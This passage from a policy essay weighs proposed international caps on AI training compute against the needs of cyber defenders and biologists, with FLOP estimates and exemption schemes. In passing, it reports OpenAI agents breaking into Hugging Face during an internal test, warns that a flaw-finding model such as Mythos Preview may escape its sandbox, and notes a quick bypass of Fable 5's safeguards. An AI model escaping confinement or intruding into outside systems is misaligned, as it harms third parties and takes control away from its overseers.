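The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in banning any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. The draft also bans further training of existing models beyond 10²³ FLOP, because companies could otherwise keep improving those models. Scher and colleagues kept the 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP limits in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

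This would be a freeze, so companies could go on running existing models, though anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in an inspected data centre. Defenders could probably keep improving their scaffolds too, since the draft restricts research on training methods and chips, not on ways of using a finished model.

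Under the draft, a new international agency could allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft names safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but not cyber defence, though the agency's head could add other activities that seem safe. The United States and China could each veto an exception, so China could block an American plan to train a better bug finder.

ControlAI, a campaign group, would rely more on regulation and less on bans. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to deal with the risk of extinction from AI for at least 20 years. In one policy brief, ControlAI proposes requiring developers to get a licence to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. In another, it proposes automatically approving applications of a licensed model that don't make the model significantly more capable. Most security products would meet that condition, though a very good scaffold might not.

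ControlAI would also ban some abilities in models of any size, including the ability to break out of the environment the model runs in. That could cause problems for defenders, because a model that can find flaws in the software that keeps programs apart, as Mythos Preview did, may be able to escape through them.

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed the highest limit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would ban models that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which was more than anyone had used when he wrote in March 2025. It would also bar any AI system from running faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By his figures, that is roughly 100,000 H100s working on one system, so the limit would affect few defenders.

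Other proposals fall within this range. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists two, 10²⁴ FLOP from Trager and others, and 10²⁵ FLOP from the campaign group PauseAI. Few such drafts existed when Miotti and Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In "Pacing the Frontier", the best-known appeal of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The appeal, published on 28 July, contains no limit, and the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An AI policy specialist who had talked to many of them told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

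The copy of the signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir made that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later put the total at 1,324. OpenAI also backed the idea as a company, in a statement that thezvi quotes. A week earlier, it had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

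The signatories were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors. A limit on that work might not affect defenders, because a company can scan its code for flaws without training a new model. It would be hard to base the limit on a model's skills, though, since a model that writes and tests code well is useful both for designing successors and for finding flaws. The signatories have not proposed disarming defenders, so citing their statement as a plan to do that misrepresents it.

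### Which models the limits would cover

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much data it learned from can estimate its training computation with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. METAGENE-1, the model trained on sewage, has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 370 billion tokens of genetic sequence:

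6 × 7 billion × 370 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters. The table applies the formula to several models and shows how each proposal would treat a new model of the same size. Leading developers rarely publish the necessary figures, so the last row describes a hypothetical model.

| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Training FLOP | MIRI's draft | ControlAI's training licence | Aguirre's cap |
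|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METAGENE-1 | 7 billion | 370 billion | 1.6 × 10²² (estimated) | Needs approval | Not needed | Allowed |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | 20 trillion (assumed) | 4 × 10²³ (estimated) | Needs approval | Not needed | Allowed |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ (estimated) | Illegal | Not needed | Allowed |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | Not published | 5 × 10²⁴ (published estimate) | Illegal | Not needed | Allowed |
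| Invented frontier model | 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 6 × 10²⁶ (guess) | Illegal | Needed | Allowed |

Evo 2 is a large AI model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation. Models in the same family helped design the bacteria-killing viruses that Londoño wanted to protect from a pause. ControlAI and Aguirre would set their limits far above Evo 2. MIRI's draft would bar anyone from training a similar model without an exception, perhaps one for medical technology.

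GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, got the only A+ on the old OpenBSD flaw. Defenders could keep it under any of these proposals, but MIRI's draft would stop anyone from training a successor with as much computation. The published estimate of its training computation, which Scher and colleagues cite, is higher than the formula would give even for 100 trillion tokens. This may be because the formula leaves out some of the computation in later training, such as generating practice answers.

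The last row is the least certain. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation used to train frontier models grew four to five times a year. If that continued for the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, the largest training runs became 11 to 17 times as big, and some may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre would ban both training and using models above his limit. A limit that seemed far off in 2025 could therefore force existing models out of use if a government adopted it unchanged now, though Aguirre says governments should adjust the number.

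### Exempting small models

A threshold on training computation already exempts every system below it, without anyone having to judge what the system is for. Inspectors would verify compliance by tracking chips and checking how large data centres use them.

Small clusters are the weak point of a cap. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A group with 16 unmonitored chips could hardly train a banned model, but without asking for approval it could train another METAGENE-1 in about 11 days, or give an existing open-weight model the full 10²³ FLOP of further training in about 73 days. Enforcement for training runs of that size would depend on honesty and whistleblowers.

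Researchers also keep finding ways to do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. This would help defenders who rely on permitted models, but attackers could use the same models, so MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Lawyers at LawAI, a legal research organisation, regard compute thresholds as effective but would combine them with other tools and have a capable body regularly update which models a law covers. They want to avoid what LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls "governance misspecification", in which the measure used in a law stops tracking what lawmakers care about.

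Distillation could cause this, because it gives a small model skills that would otherwise have taken far more computation. Aguirre would count the large model's training too. Suppose a security company used a frontier model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a bug finder with only 10²³ FLOP. Under Aguirre's rule, the bug finder would count as slightly more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would be illegal. Under MIRI's draft, which counts the computation in each training run, the same bug finder would be a medium-sized model that inspectors could approve.

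Aguirre's rule closes a large loophole but puts defenders at some disadvantage, since a small distilled model is what a hospital or a volunteer maintainer could afford to run. It would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but this rule would require them to trace the sources of billions of words of training data, and much of the internet now contains text that models wrote. Companies have their own reasons to want stricter rules. Willison reports that Anthropic, whose models rivals would like to copy, has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

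Proposals also differ on whether later stages of training should count toward a cap. They should if the aim is to stop progress, since GLM-5.3's gains came from them. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP would restrict later training but leave room for the adjustments that defenders usually make. For example, training a 31-billion-parameter model on 10 billion extra tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would not need approval. Removing the safety training from an open-weight model would not need approval either.

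### Exempting a field of work

A law could instead exempt whole fields, such as medicine, and let developers train larger models for them. MIRI's draft partly does this by encouraging research on drug discovery, medical diagnosis and other specific applications, as long as the research doesn't advance general ability. The agency's staff would check the training code and data before a large run began. These checks work best when the data is distinctive. DNA sequences look nothing like the text used to train a chatbot, so the staff would soon notice if a "medical" model was also learning to write computer programs.

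Source code is a much worse basis for an exemption. A model trained only on programs and bug reports would be narrow by any test of its data, yet it could be one of the world's best attack tools. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that telling benign from dangerous AI is one of the hard parts of verifying a treaty.

Inspection has its own risks for cyber defence. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP, and agency staff could examine all the training data. If a company trained its bug finder on unpatched flaws, those staff would see them. They could not take copies out of the building, but a flaw can be a mistake in a single line of code, which they could remember.

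In biology, the narrowest models may deserve the closest attention. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. METAGENE-1 was trained with well under that amount, and Evo 2 with about 22 times as much as the threshold. The order required only reports, so it would not have stopped anyone from training either model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

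Aguirre similarly suggests that an expert AI system for virology should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and cannot act by itself. But a lower threshold would still miss some hazards. EVEscape is far smaller than a language model, and someone who wanted a vaccine to fail could use the same list of escape mutations that helps vaccine makers prepare.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. That leaves the model with less information about those viruses, but its weights are public, so someone with the right data and enough skill could train it on them afterwards. A field exemption for biology would therefore have to address whether developers may publish the weights, as well as what they train on. A health agency could run a closed model for its own laboratories, though smaller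 laboratories elsewhere would then need its permission to use the model.

### Exempting defensive use

Bug finding is the hardest case because defensive and offensive requests can be identical. Suppose a law let a company train a model above the limit and sell it only for defence. The company would have to check how customers used it, and a regulator could audit the company's logs. But a request like "fix this code", which Amazon's researchers made, would look the same in the logs whether the customer maintained the code or planned to attack someone who used it.

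A company can reduce the opportunity for misuse by controlling what the model produces, as Anthropic does with Claude Security. It could also require proof that a customer owns the code. That works for a bank's private software, but anyone can download OpenSSL's code and claim to be checking it for their own use. The company could report flaws in such code only to the code's maintainers, who may already have more reports than they can handle.

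Aguirre would base the rules on three properties: how independently a system acts, how broad its abilities are, and whether it performs at an expert's level. A program that only reads code and lists flaws could qualify for lighter rules if nobody could easily turn it into an agent. An agent such as Mythos 5 is strong in all three, so a government would have to approve its developer's safety plan before training. The developer would also have to show before release that the model resisted malicious use. That would be difficult, since Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release.

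Supporters of a cap have a more fundamental objection, which is that a rule about use applies only after a model has been trained. Harm can occur as early as internal testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test inside the company. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should therefore stop dangerous systems before training, since otherwise they would have to control every use as well. If the danger comes from what a model might do on its own, its owner's defensive purpose makes little difference.

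### Exempting vetted users

Governments and companies already restrict some models to approved users. During the June suspension, officials drew up a list of American institutions that could use Mythos 5. Nolan reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found it had abilities like those of Anthropic's suspended models. Under a cap, officials could use a similar list to specify who may use an otherwise illegal model.

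The developer or a government agency would verify each user's identity and purpose. This is easier than interpreting individual requests, but every approved organisation gives attackers another way to get access, since they could steal a password or bribe an employee. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance each year of letting an attacker use its access. The table shows the chance that at least one does.

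| Approved organisations | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

A breach of this kind gives the attacker an account rather than the model, so the developer can close the account once somebody notices. Even so, a list long enough to include the volunteers who maintain PHP and the staff of regional hospitals would almost certainly let in some attackers. A short list would be safer but would leave out the defenders with the least help. Officials could also use the list to reward companies they liked, or remove a company that had sued them.

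Supporters of a cap can answer that a short list would also help organizations that aren't on it, because patches spread. If twenty well-run teams scanned widely used software such as browsers and operating systems, a hospital would benefit without using the model, as long as it installed the updates. But those scans wouldn't cover a program that the hospital's own contractor wrote ten years ago.

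### A public defensive project

A government could also do the defensive work itself. Aguirre wants the United States to launch a national effort to make software verifiably secure, using AI tools to rewrite existing programs in a form that people can prove safe. He compares his national AI programme in scale to the Apollo project.

Such a project might not need an exemption. Claude has already written proofs for 123 libraries, and under a freeze the government could pay to run the same models on thousands more. It could also pay for more reviewers and maintainers, since a shortage of them delays many patches. This funding would probably help defenders who lack money and staff more than permission to use a stronger model would.

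A more ambitious exemption would let a closed government laboratory train a model above the cap and release only patches and proofs. The model's weights would stay in the building, and no outside customer could misuse it. Outsiders could check the proofs with an ordinary proof checker, without trusting the laboratory.

Outsiders could not check whether the laboratory had reported every flaw it found. If it found 1,000 and reported 950, nobody outside would know about the other 50, which an intelligence agency might want to keep for spying. A laboratory run jointly by several countries would make this harder to hide, but staff from each country would learn of every flaw before the patch existed, and any of them might pass the details to their own government. The United States and China both depend on Linux, so they have good reason to fix it together, but they have much less reason to cooperate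 on software that only one of them uses.

Rivals might also see a national project as cheating. A large model trained to protect software looks the same from outside as one trained to attack it, and a country that suspected an attack programme might start its own. Vitalik Buterin's proposed pause avoids this by stopping every industrial chip at once, but that would include defenders' chips.

### When permitted models fall behind

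Any exemption that relies on existing models has to account for those models becoming outdated. The training data for a 2026 model won't cover a programming language released in 2030 or a virus that appears in 2031.

Supporters of a cap have a fairly good answer to the problem that an old model lacks recent knowledge. Defenders can give the model new documents to read as it works, or train it further. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow them to train a model that uses a trillion parameters on about 17 billion new tokens, roughly the text of 170,000 books. That should be enough for many years of security reports. A developer who needed more could ask to do several such runs. Each would need approval, so inspectors could refuse if the runs were adding up to a better general model.

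New documents won't help if a model can't reason well enough to use them. A global cap would limit most attackers in the same way, but it might not limit a state with a secret programme, and a pandemic can start without anyone using AI. Aguirre accepts that people would wait longer for cures, which he calls "a real cost", but he thinks the wait is worth it because rushing could end in an irreversible disaster.

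He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models such as GPT-4, improved by fine-tuning, could drive 20 or 30 years of economic growth. Defenders have reason to be wary of that reassurance, because the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge improved greatly between 2024 and 2025, partly because of the models. If a cap had stopped progress at GPT-4, defenders might never have had AI that could write proofs for whole libraries, but attackers would not have had AI that could build exploits at Mythos's level either.

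Aguirre offers a partial solution. He expects developers with a fixed computation budget to use perhaps half of it on general training and the rest on making a model excellent at a narrow range of tasks. A bug finder or vaccine designer built this way could be better at its task than today's general models. Whether regulators should welcome such a model depends on the task, because a model that specializes in finding bugs would also be a specialist in attack.

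Scher and colleagues doubt that better defences could make a cap unnecessary. They expect advanced AI to lead to at least one weapon too hard to defend against, and think attackers may have the advantage for a time even where defenders eventually win. On this view, wanting a stronger defensive model is a poor reason to allow a stronger general model. The argument depends on what models above the limit would make possible, which nobody can test in advance. It is more persuasive for a large step past today's frontier than for a small step past 10²⁴ FLOP, a level many models have already passed without disaster.

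Under MIRI's draft, the agency's head could change the computation limits immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. The United States and China would both have to agree to extend the change. The clause is probably meant for tightening the limits, but it would also allow loosening them. With 16,000 H100s running at half their top speed, a health agency could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days. The model would still exist when the permission ended, so the two governments would also need to agree beforehand on who would hold it and when they would delete it.
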